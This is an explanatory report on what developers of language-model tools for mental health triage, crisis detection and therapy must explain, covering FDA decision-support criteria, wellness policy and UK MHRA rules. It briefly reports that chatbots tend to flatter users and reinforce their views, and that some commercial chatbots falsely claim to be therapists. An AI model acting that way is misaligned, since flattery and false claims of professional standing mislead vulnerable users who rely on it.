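# Explanation obligations for language models in mental health care

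## How language models are used in mental health care, and what explaining them can mean

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. In mental health care, companies and health services use language models and related software mainly for triage, crisis detection and conversation meant as treatment, as in therapy chatbots. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and which service should provide it. Crisis detection means flagging signs of imminent self-harm, suicide or violence in what a person writes or says. Some products also suggest diagnoses or treatments to clinicians.

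Many people turn to chatbots without going through a health service. Almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. These chatbots are often general-purpose products that their makers do not sell for medical use.

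What should the developers of these systems have to explain, and to whom? The question is partly legal, because US medical device law treats some software differently when a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. But people use "explanation" to mean several different things, and a developer can provide one in full while omitting the rest.

### The uses, with an example of each

Limbic Access, made by the London company Limbic, is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression. About 40% of the programme's services use it, according to *Information about the technologies*, part of an assessment by NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. Someone who wants help types to the chatbot instead of phoning or filling in a form. The chatbot checks eligibility, asks about symptoms and runs standard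 questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 for depression. It then files a report in the service's patient records.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot system that shows the clinician a risk level, the main and secondary problems the software has inferred, the problem the patient considers most important, and the questionnaire scores. If a patient indicates acute risk, such as an intention to die by suicide, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and sends a crisis alert to the mental health service.

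The report can affect a patient's care before any clinician has met them. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) found that staff at one provider used the chatbot's information to sort cases by severity and to book longer first appointments for complex or severe cases. Over ten months, 21,568 patients came to that provider through the chatbot. Both papers come largely from Limbic's own researchers. They describe the software's inferences as machine learning, a broader category than language models, so Limbic Access may not use a language model. Language models have been moving into the same work, however. *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compared three versions of GPT-4 with clinicians on 22 written psychiatric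 emergencies.

One example of crisis detection is Trusted Contact, a feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, from data that OpenAI released in autumn 2025, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes how the feature works. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch with them first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and the contact receives a message only if the team sees a serious risk.

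The therapy example, Unpacked, also comes from Limbic. It is an AI voice agent that gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by telephone to people with depression or anxiety on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Clinicians review the content of the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Patients with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders cannot use it. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by the device consultancy Innolitics, describes the design. One layer of software screens everything the patient says, routes anyone who seems at risk to a human, and otherwise writes tightly constrained instructions for a general-purpose language model. The model drafts a reply, which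 another layer checks before the patient hears it.

Assistants for clinicians are harder to identify with one product, because the function tends to be built into products that do other things. The review *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* reports that language models can support diagnosis and treatment planning in psychiatry, and that their reasoning on written cases typically agrees with clinical guidelines. The chatbot Limbic Access also suggests diagnostic labels, for which a clinician would most want reasons. NICE assessed the chatbot as a tool for collecting information and excluded the suggested labels, because the Talking Therapies manual says nobody should assign such labels before a full assessment led by a clinician.

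Suggestions also bring the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system proposes. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, clinical and patient experts worried that the algorithms in some intake tools might present information selectively and so push clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. The committee still rated the tools low risk, reasoning that they inform clinicians' judgement rather than replace it. That reasoning depends on clinicians exercising their own judgement. In Mircea and colleagues' survey of 131 NHS clinicians, respondents found assessments easier and less mentally demanding when they had the chatbot's report, but the survey did not measure whether they noticed when the report was wrong.

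### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The software splits the text so far into tokens and turns them into numbers. The model combines these with its parameters, which are billions of other numbers, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of this randomness, the same question may get different answers.

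Developers set a model's parameters by training it on vast amounts of text. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later training favours replies that people or automated graders score highly. This can produce behaviour nobody intended, and GAO warns that chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their point of view.

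The PHQ-9 has nine questions, each worth 0 to 3 points, and the result is their sum, so a clinician who doubts a total of 16 can add it up again. A decision tree, a written series of branching questions, is almost as easy to follow. Unpacked contains one, based on a CBT manual, for choosing what to do next in a session. A language model has no such list inside it. If it rates a message as urgent when the writer mentions a plan to die, that behaviour comes from many parameters acting together, and no single parameter holds the rule. The same parameters also help produce replies about cooking or tax. Researchers can trace parts of the calculation, but they cannot yet turn all of it into statements that a nurse could check.

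Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that regulators are moving beyond the point where they can "really see completely under the hood". The makers of medical products may not know much more about how the underlying model works, since many build on one that another company trained.

### Which of these products are medical devices

Software is legally a medical device if its purpose is medical. That depends mostly on its intended use, which is what the maker says or implies the product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, held an advisory meeting on generative AI in mental health in November 2025. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new text, images or speech. For that meeting, FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined digital mental health devices as products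 intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition.

Two chatbots can therefore hold much the same conversation and have different legal positions. Most mental health apps on the market are consumer wellness products that the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised. One is Slingshot AI's Ash, which offers help with stress and relationship problems. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Slingshot's Thomas Hull told the committee that such tools are low risk, that current rules already deal with the main dangers, and that the app repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research disagreed, arguing that the line between wellness tools and devices does not hold because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A disclaimer establishes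 the maker's intended use but has much less control over what a distressed person brings to the conversation.

At the start of December 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition. GAO reported on 20 November that no chatbot for mental health care had marketing authorisation. A government spokesperson had earlier told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices the FDA had authorised, in any field of medicine, was generative. In late September, Moen (2026) checked the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices for *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker on an app company's website, and found 1,614 entries, none of them generative AI for mental health. The FDA has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive, so the official statements are stronger evidence than this count.

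The agency does authorise other mental health software. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reports that the FDA cleared a prescription smartphone app for adults with schizophrenia to use alongside care from a clinician. Moen notes that the app is not conversational AI.

Unpacked is on the American market without authorisation, through an FDA pilot called TEMPO. Under the pilot, the agency chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while companies collect data on real patients. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot are effective for the uses under study. Innolitics nevertheless takes Limbic's selection to mean that the FDA found the clinical evidence sufficient for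 the market.

### Five things people call an explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation is the stated reason. A language model asked why it rated a patient as low risk will write a paragraph of reasons, often a sensible one. It generates that paragraph the same way it generates all its text, one token at a time. Experiments are needed to determine whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the rating.

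If an assistant recommends a treatment and cites a clinical guideline, the clinician can open the guideline and see whether it supports the advice. This works even if the model arrived at the advice without using the guideline, because the clinician is checking the advice rather than the model's reasoning. The citation may, however, be irrelevant or invented.

Some tools show which parts of the input affected the output. A crisis detector, for example, might highlight the phrases in a message that raised its risk score. One simple way to find these phrases is to delete each one in turn and measure how much the score changes. The highlights show which phrases raised the score but not why they should count as signs of risk, and a highlighted phrase may still be a joke or a song lyric.

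Documentation describes the whole system: what data the developer used, how the parts fit together, and how well they performed in tests. Innolitics passes on test results for Limbic's therapy system. The component that checks for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others has an F1 score of 0.69 on a dataset of 2,626 messages. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and a perfect score is 1. Innolitics adds that the dataset sizes seem to include examples used for tuning as well as testing, which makes the score harder to interpret. Even a perfect score would not show whether the component classified a particular message correctly.

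There is also the record of what the system did: the input text, the output, the time, the software version, and what any human did next. The version matters because the language model inside Unpacked is designed to be replaceable, and anyone trying to reconstruct a session would need to know which model was running that day.

### Four people who might need one

A clinician needs an explanation that is about the patient at hand and can be used within minutes. The patient or user needs to know, in plain words, that software is involved, what it does with their answers and how to correct it. Regulators have to judge a product across everyone who will use it, and may see material that the public does not. For example, the FDA has proposed letting companies that build underlying models file information about them with the agency in confidence. After harm has occurred, an investigator, such as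 a coroner or a hospital safety team, has to establish what happened.

How much to disclose can differ between people involved in the same alert. In OpenAI's feature, trained staff review the situation, while the trusted contact can learn only that the user has discussed suicide. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that OpenAI withholds the transcript to protect the user's privacy.

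An invented intake case, loosely modelled on the reports that Limbic Access produces, shows how much these needs can differ. A man of 52 refers himself to a talking therapy service through a chatbot that runs on a language model. His PHQ-9 score is 16, which indicates moderately severe depression. He also writes that he has not seen the point of most days since his brother died. The chatbot's report lists probable depression, no acute risk and a standard appointment. It gives two reasons, his score and the absence of any stated plan or intention to end his life.

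The report serves the clinician who opens it the next morning fairly well. It gives her the score, the man's own sentence and the reasoning meant to connect them to the rating. She may well disagree with it. She would want to ask him about not seeing the point of most days, so she looks up his answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question, on thoughts of being better off dead, and phones him before lunch.

The man has a confirmation email with a date. He does not know that software rated his risk, or that his remark about his brother did not affect the rating, so he has no reason to add anything. Forwarding the clinician's version to him would not solve this. "No acute risk" is useful shorthand to her, but he could easily read it as meaning that he is not ill enough to deserve help.

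A regulator would learn very little from the report, however good its two reasons were, because the regulator needs to know how often the chatbot gives a low rating to people who turn out to be in danger, and whether that changes when the developer switches to a new model. If the man died before his appointment, an investigator would need the full text he typed, the software version that processed it, and the time the clinician opened the file. The two reasons would be good evidence of what the clinician was shown, but much weaker evidence of why the software rated him as it did.

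## The American test: can a clinician review the basis independently?

American law exempts some medical software from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act created this exemption in December 2016 by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section removes five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a medical device, including electronic patient records, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and, in paragraph (1)(E), decision support for clinicians.

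*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, gives the FDA's current interpretation of that paragraph. It made a small correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced one from 2022. Guidance is not binding, so developers may take any other approach that satisfies the statute. In practice they plan with it in mind, because the FDA decides which unauthorised products to pursue.

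The exemption applies to individual software functions, so one product can be partly exempt. If a chatbot summarises a patient's intake answers for a psychologist and also coaches the patient through exercises for panic disorder, the FDA would look at the two functions separately.

### The four criteria

To be exempt, a function has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests blood or other samples, or a pattern or signal from measuring equipment.
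2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. The developer intends it to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. The developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

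Software that passes is exempt decision support, which the FDA calls Non-Device CDS.

Criteria 1 and 2 mostly concern the software's inputs. A patient's typed description of their insomnia involves no measuring equipment, and the FDA counts symptoms as medical information. So most text-based mental health tools should pass both, although none of the guidance's examples uses a questionnaire. Unusual inputs need support from what the FDA calls "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A tool that inferred depression from how often someone writes "I" would need published evidence that the measure matters to patient care.

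Software that analyses the sound of a patient's voice has a bigger problem, which came up at an FDA online town hall on 11 March 2026. In the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a questioner described software, validated in a peer-reviewed study, that analyses voice characteristics in a short recording and makes mental health recommendations to a clinician. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official who works on assessing digital health technology, answered that it would likely fail criterion 1, because it analyses a signal or pattern, and also criterion 2. Deoras did not discuss software that only turns speech into text and then analyses the words, as a telephone intake agent might.

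Criterion 3 limits what the software can output and who can receive it. The FDA accepts a list of diagnostic or treatment options, ranked or unranked, and a list of possible next steps. It does not accept a specific diagnosis or an instruction to give a particular treatment, because it considers that these direct the professional's judgement. The recipient must be licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care.

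Criterion 4 depends on what the developer intends, so exempt software does not become a device just because a psychologist accepts every suggestion without reading it. But the FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can do the review. When asked what those tests should look like, Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request results if it questioned whether a product met the criterion.

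### What the clinician should receive

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting criterion 4. The developer should state the software's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it covers. It should identify the information the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have. The developer should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data (so that clinicians can judge whether the people in it resemble their own patients) and the results of validation studies. Lastly, the output should show relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted input.

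A developer can put most of this in a manual. Only the facts about the patient have to appear with each recommendation. If a tool uses the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, its output should show that a patient skipped the question about thoughts of being better off dead. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example by comparing the patient's details with the criteria in a guideline.

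These recommendations also apply to complex and proprietary software, but they do not include disclosing source code or a model's parameters. The FDA names "AI/ML techniques" as one method that a developer might summarise. Covington, a law firm, says the guidance does not address AI, which is correct except for that mention. A company that builds on a language model could describe its method in a paragraph, but it would find the data harder to describe if another company had trained the model and kept the training text secret. Faegre Drinker (2026), also a law firm, warns that the more the software is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will treat it as a device.

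Clinicians need both disclosure and enough time to use it. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It is concerned about automation bias, which it says can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. It argues that urgency makes this bias worse, and it does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions able to meet criterion 4.

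The law firm Cooley objects to this reasoning in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, pointing out that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, and experiments with clinicians would be better evidence of how large the bias is. But part of the FDA's argument does not depend on bias, because even a sceptical nurse with thirty seconds to act cannot read the studies behind a recommendation.

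### What changed from 2022

The 2022 guidance was stricter about software that gives one answer. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote two passages from it that the FDA has since removed. Under the first, software was a device if it selected a single output for the user instead of giving a list of options. Under the second, software was also a device if it gave a risk score for a particular disease or told a clinician that a patient might be showing signs of one.

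The FDA still holds that a specific output fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The policy covers, for example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

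Cooley describes software with a single recommendation as potentially exempt, which goes further than the guidance, which offers only enforcement discretion. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) explains that the FDA can withdraw this discretion from a product, or a whole category of products, if it later decides that controls are necessary. A company with exempt software has firmer protection because its exemption comes from the statute.

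Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". This is awkward in mental health care, where a patient with moderate depression can often choose between talking therapy and medication. If a tool named only one, its developer would struggle to show that the other was inappropriate.

In 2022 the FDA also treated urgency as a reason to fail criterion 3, but it now considers urgency under criterion 4. Covington expects the outcome for urgent software to be the same. The FDA also now advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overloading the clinician. Gonzalez and Newberger take this and similar wording to mean that the agency expects less detail in labelling than before, which they welcome for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They are less comfortable with the overall direction. The FDA made the changes without seeking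 public comment, and they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if they come from software that has not been properly validated.

### What happens to software that fails

Software that fails the test can still be legal, but it must comply with ordinary device law. That law sets requirements for registration, labelling, quality management and the reporting of harm, and often requires FDA review before sale.

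In the guidance's mammogram example, software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for the clinician. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails criterion 4 because the clinician cannot tell which information it considered, whether the developer kept the test data separate from the training data, or which variables had the most influence. The FDA therefore concludes that the software is a device. The developer could add the missing information and claim the exemption, or leave the software as it is and satisfy the device requirements.

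Software that fails another criterion is still a device, however well it explains its output. Criterion 1, for example, excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that analyses brain scans is a device even if it explains every finding perfectly.

Criterion 4 is a condition of the exemption, so it does not require a regulated device to explain each output. The law leaves the checking to clinicians if they can check each recommendation; otherwise, the regulator examines the product. An authorised triage device could therefore give a psychologist less information about a particular patient's rating than an exempt tool would.

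Labelling rules only partly fill this gap, because labelling describes the product in general, not the reasons for one patient's rating. Device labelling must give adequate directions for use, and the FDA also reviews the labelling of products that need its approval. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that labelling describe a model's inputs, outputs, development data, performance and limitations. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reports that this guidance was on the FDA's B-list, its lower-priority list, for fiscal year 2026.

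Congress also let the health secretary end the exemption for a software function that would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and allow comment.

### The depression tool that failed

One of the guidance's examples of a regulated device is software that gives a clinician a ranked list of FDA-authorised treatments for depression. It ranks them by analysing the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies, using the diagnosis, demographics and similar information from the patient's record.

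The developer had disclosed the software's intended use, the professionals who would use it, the patients it covered and the information it took from the record. The decision was not urgent, and the FDA assumed that the clinician had the time and training to assess the studies. The software failed the test because it did not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that most closely matched the patient, or give considerations such as warnings and contraindications.

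The guidance also describes a very similar tool that ranks cancer drugs and meets criterion 4. Comparing the two shows what the depression tool would need to meet it.

| Information for the clinician | Depression tool | Cancer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Patient information the software used | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer selected the studies | Not mentioned | Yes |
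| Full study reports | No | Yes, with a summary of each study's strength |
| Basis of the ranking | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Studies that best match this patient | No | Yes |
| Warnings and contraindications | No | Yes |

The summaries of strength include the number of patients, the outcome measures and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random. With these additions, a psychiatrist who saw an unfamiliar drug at the top of the list could open the study behind it and find, for example, that all 60 participants were over 65. She could then discount the study when treating a 24-year-old. She could assess the evidence herself without knowing how the software had searched the database.

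### A language model in place of the database

Suppose a language model ranks the treatments after reading a clinician's intake notes. Responding to an FDA town hall question about how criterion 4 applies to large language models, Deoras said that software built on one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently. The answer leaves open what counts as the "basis" when no single study or rule produced the ranking.

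Many developers would try to meet this test with retrieval. The software searches a library of clinical guidelines for passages relevant to the notes and adds them to the model's input. The clinician then sees the ranking together with those passages.

There is a good case that the passages can count as the basis. The statute refers to the basis for the recommendations, which can mean the evidence that supports them. The FDA asks for background on "underlying sources", and one of its examples that pass the test lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria. The FDA also allows developers to enable independent review by other means.

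But the kidney software implements the guidelines, so its list follows from them. A language model can read a guideline and still rank treatments according to patterns from its training. The FDA objected that clinicians could not see the key variables behind the mammogram tool's recommendations, which suggests that the agency cares about what influenced the output as well as what supports it. A developer could remove or alter the retrieved passage and check whether the ranking changes, which would give some evidence of the passage's influence.

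In an invented example, a 29-year-old woman has felt low for four months. Her intake notes mention that last spring she barely slept for a week, felt unstoppable and spent her savings. The software ranks an antidepressant first and cognitive behavioural therapy second, and it shows a real guideline passage that recommends both for depression. But the week in spring may have been a manic episode, and in someone with bipolar disorder an antidepressant alone can trigger another. A clinician who checked the ranking only against the guideline would find nothing wrong.

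To catch the mistake, she would have to see which facts the software took from the notes and which it ignored. The FDA's wording supports asking for this, since the agency wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". The order of the list also matters. If the guideline recommends two treatments equally and the software lists one first, the passage gives no basis for that order, and the tool has much the same defect as the depression software.

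Retrieved guidelines can reasonably count as the basis if they determine the recommendation and the clinician can see how they apply to the patient. One way to meet these conditions is to have the language model only extract facts from the notes and quote the sentence behind each one. Ordinary software would then compare those facts with the guideline's criteria. The clinician could check the quotations against the notes and follow the comparison herself. The model might still miss the week in spring, so she would need the full notes beside the extracted facts. The FDA has not ruled on a design like this.

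### A triage score and a crisis alert

Suppose a language model reads new patients' intake answers and gives a psychologist a score from 1 to 10 for how soon each person needs a first appointment. The input is typed medical information and the user is a health care professional, but the score fails criterion 3 because it is a single output. Asked about software that gives a single risk score, Deoras said the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion where such a score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The developer would still have to satisfy criterion 4, for example by showing which answers raised the score and which questions the patient left blank.

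The guidance's nearest comparison is back pain. The FDA will not enforce device requirements for software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, such as a referral to a spine specialist. It will enforce them if the software does the same for acute pain after an injury, when the patient might need immediate treatment. It also regulates a stroke triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. Ordering a waiting list for talking therapy looks like the chronic back pain case, while deciding who should go to an emergency department tonight looks like the stroke case.

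Intake software can inform both routine and urgent decisions, because the same form collects answers from people with mild anxiety and from people in danger. A report that rates someone as "no acute risk" may look like routine sorting, which the psychologist may have all morning to read. If the rating is wrong, the decision was urgent and the psychologist had no prompt to act quickly. The FDA's account of automation bias calls this an error of omission. The guidance does not settle whether a reassuring rating counts as support for a time-critical decision.

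Crisis alerts are more clearly devices. The guidance's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. Such software counts as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and because the alarm supports an urgent decision. The FDA does not mention suicide here, but an alert that a patient has just described a plan to die tonight has both features. Attaching better reasons to the alert would not make it exempt, because the clinician would have too little time to review them. Enforcement discretion would not apply either, since software must meet criterion 4 to receive it.

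Deoras said that an alert can be exempt if it informs the user of recommendations that meet all four criteria, and that the question is whether the professional has enough time to consider their basis. An acute care setting does not decide this on its own. Deoras explained that the cardiovascular software failed because the clinician would not have time to review the basis, but added that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail.

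Under that approach, a note telling a psychiatrist that a patient due next week has mentioned an old suicide attempt could well pass the test. A message such as "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas", written in October, is much harder to classify. Covington points out that the FDA has not said when a decision is time-critical, and the time a clinician has to review each alert also depends on how many others arrive with it.

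### Software for crisis-line volunteers

A crisis line might use similar software to put the most urgent messages first or to suggest questions to a volunteer. But Criterion 3 requires the user to be a health care professional. The FDA's definition includes nurses, psychologists, clinical social workers and "any other practitioner or allied health professional", but all of them must hold a licence, registration or certificate to administer health care.

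A volunteer whose only qualification is the crisis line's own training course probably falls outside this definition. The crisis line could argue that it is a "governing body" and that its course certificate counts. That argument seems weak, because the phrase follows "State, territory" and the certificate would have to authorise the holder to administer health care. A licensed social worker who volunteers would qualify, so two people on the same shift could use the same screen with different legal consequences. The developer's intended user matters most, so software designed for all volunteers should not come within the exemption just because one of them is a social worker.

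The FDA wrote the definition for this guidance, and a developer could argue for a broader reading of the statute. The developer could also argue that its software has no medical purpose and so needs no exemption. That argument would be easier to make for a tool that divides conversations evenly among volunteers than for one that estimates suicide risk.

### Why therapy software cannot use the exemption

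Criteria 3 and 4 both require a professional to receive the recommendations, but a therapy chatbot talks to the patient. The FDA states that software meets the definition of a device if it supports patients or caregivers or gives them recommendations. One of its examples is software that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. A chatbot that a company offers as a treatment for depression also meets the definition, even if it gives the patient a clear explanation.

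Software that gives recommendations to patients appears to fail criterion 3 even when a clinician supervises its use. Another town hall question concerned software in an ultrasound device that a patient operates under medical oversight. Deoras answered that it would fail the criterion if its purpose was to give recommendations to the patient. In Limbic's Unpacked, clinicians review the telephone sessions, but the therapy goes to the patient. Software that summarised those sessions for a clinician would be a separate function and might qualify.

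According to Covington, drafts that preceded the FDA's 2022 guidance proposed more lenient treatment, through enforcement discretion, for certain decision support aimed at consumers. The agency dropped the proposal in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. New policy may come from guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatment devices, including computerised behavioural therapy, which FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists as planned. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI does not change policy.

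### Wellness products and general-purpose chatbots

The four criteria do not apply to many of the chatbots that people use for emotional support, because the FDA does not treat them as devices. Whether a product is a device depends largely on its intended use, so a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot for writing and research, and makes no medical claims, can argue that it is not selling a device, even if many of its customers discuss their depression with it. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview.

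The boundary is less clear when the chatbot makes the medical claim. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. A company that advertised its product as a therapist would be claiming a medical use, but the implications are less obvious if the chatbot makes the claim in conversation and the company's terms of use contradict it.

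Companies that market their apps for emotional wellbeing can often rely on a separate policy, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency revised on 6 January. Software is not a device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with device requirements, including those on labelling. It adds that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

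Much depends on how an app words its claims. It may claim to promote relaxation, manage stress or boost self-esteem, but not to help treat an anxiety disorder. A middle category allows some references to illness. The FDA's example is software that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle.

The product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it is invasive, whether it is an implant, and whether it involves an intervention or technology, such as a laser, that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. Chatbots are neither invasive nor implanted, but the third question is broad enough to cover a conversation that encourages someone to harm themselves. DLA Piper believes this question effectively gives the FDA the final say over which products to regulate. The policy's examples are all physical, including sunlamps,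 implants and devices that stimulate the nervous system, so it gives chatbot developers little idea of when a conversation becomes too risky.

The FDA has looked beyond a company's claims before. In 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable health monitor, arguing that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. By that logic, a chatbot that took users through a course of therapy for depression might have a medical purpose however it was marketed. Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2026 policy guts the letter, because the policy lets wellness products estimate blood pressure under certain conditions. DLA Piper does not think the FDA has given up its position on WHOOP. Either way, the policy makes it harder to infer a medical purpose from what a product does.

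The policy also affects what an app can tell its users. A wellness product may notify someone that seeing a health care professional could be helpful when a result falls outside the normal range for wellness use. It may not name a condition, call the result abnormal or recommend a treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger predict that this will confuse consumers, who will learn that they should seek advice but not why. The FDA wrote the passage mainly with body sensors in mind. If it also applies to mood-tracking apps, an app could suggest a professional evaluation after three weeks of very low scores, but it could not say that the scores might be a sign of depression.

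## British and European rules on verification and explanation

British device law gives much less weight than American law to whether a clinician can check software. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has no exemption for decision support that a professional can review. It does not regulate software that does very little, including software whose calculations are so simple that an ordinary user can catch a mistake. The European Union does not recognise that category. But EU law gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them, which the American exemption does not.

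### When mental health software is a device in Britain

Under the British guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology* (version 1.3, 29 July 2026), software is a medical device if it has both a medical purpose and what the MHRA calls high functionality. The MHRA produced the guidance in partnership with NICE.

Software has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as triage, monitoring or therapy, for symptoms that a clinician might diagnose or treat. An app for poor sleep has no medical purpose if its maker offers it only for sleep problems too mild for a clinician to diagnose or treat. The app does have a medical purpose if the maker adds that it may help people with insomnia disorder or major depression.

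The MHRA judges whether a product has a medical purpose from its advertising, what typical users understand it to be for, and how people use it, as well as from the maker's description. In one of the MHRA's examples, an app's website promises better wellbeing, but health professionals regularly recommend the app for moderate depression. The maker must either treat the app as a medical device or remove any suggestion of illness and make sure that professionals stop recommending it. Use in an NHS service also points to a medical purpose, so the maker of an NHS intake chatbot would struggle to justify calling it a wellness product.

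General-purpose chatbots are mostly outside these rules. The MHRA's blog post *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only towards general purposes and makes no medical claims. The later guidance makes this a little less certain, because it takes account of actual use and many people use such chatbots for emotional support. It also counts software that "detects, flags, alarms" as performing a clinical task, and this might cover a feature that looks for suicidal messages. Neither document discusses such a feature in a general-purpose chatbot.

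The same post warns that companies building medical products on someone else's language model may not have the documentation that device standards call for, because it may not exist or may belong to the model's developer. The MHRA accepts that compliance may be difficult but does not exempt these companies.

### The easily verifiable calculation

The MHRA assesses what the software does in each of a product's functions. A function has low functionality if it only stores information, passes it on without changing or prioritising it, shows fixed content that the user selects like a chapter of a book, or performs an easily verifiable calculation. Such a function is not a device in its own right, even if its purpose is medical. A function that does anything more has high functionality. The MHRA's examples include interactive or personalised output, calculations that are not easily verifiable,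 and AI.

A calculation must meet all six of these conditions to count as easily verifiable:

1. The maker tells users what the tool is for and what its limitations are.
2. The maker tells users how it developed and validated the tool.
3. The maker explains how the tool works in terms that the intended users can understand.
4. The tool presents its result in a way that makes it easy to verify.
5. Users can see where to find more information if they need it.
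6. User studies show that a typical user understands all of this, can reliably detect an incorrect score, and can check it without aids such as a calculator.

The sixth condition is the most demanding because the MHRA requires evidence that people can catch errors, whereas American criterion 4 depends on the developer's intention. Study participants must resemble the intended users, and the setting must resemble real use, so a developer cannot test a tool for a busy clinic on volunteers who are under no time pressure.

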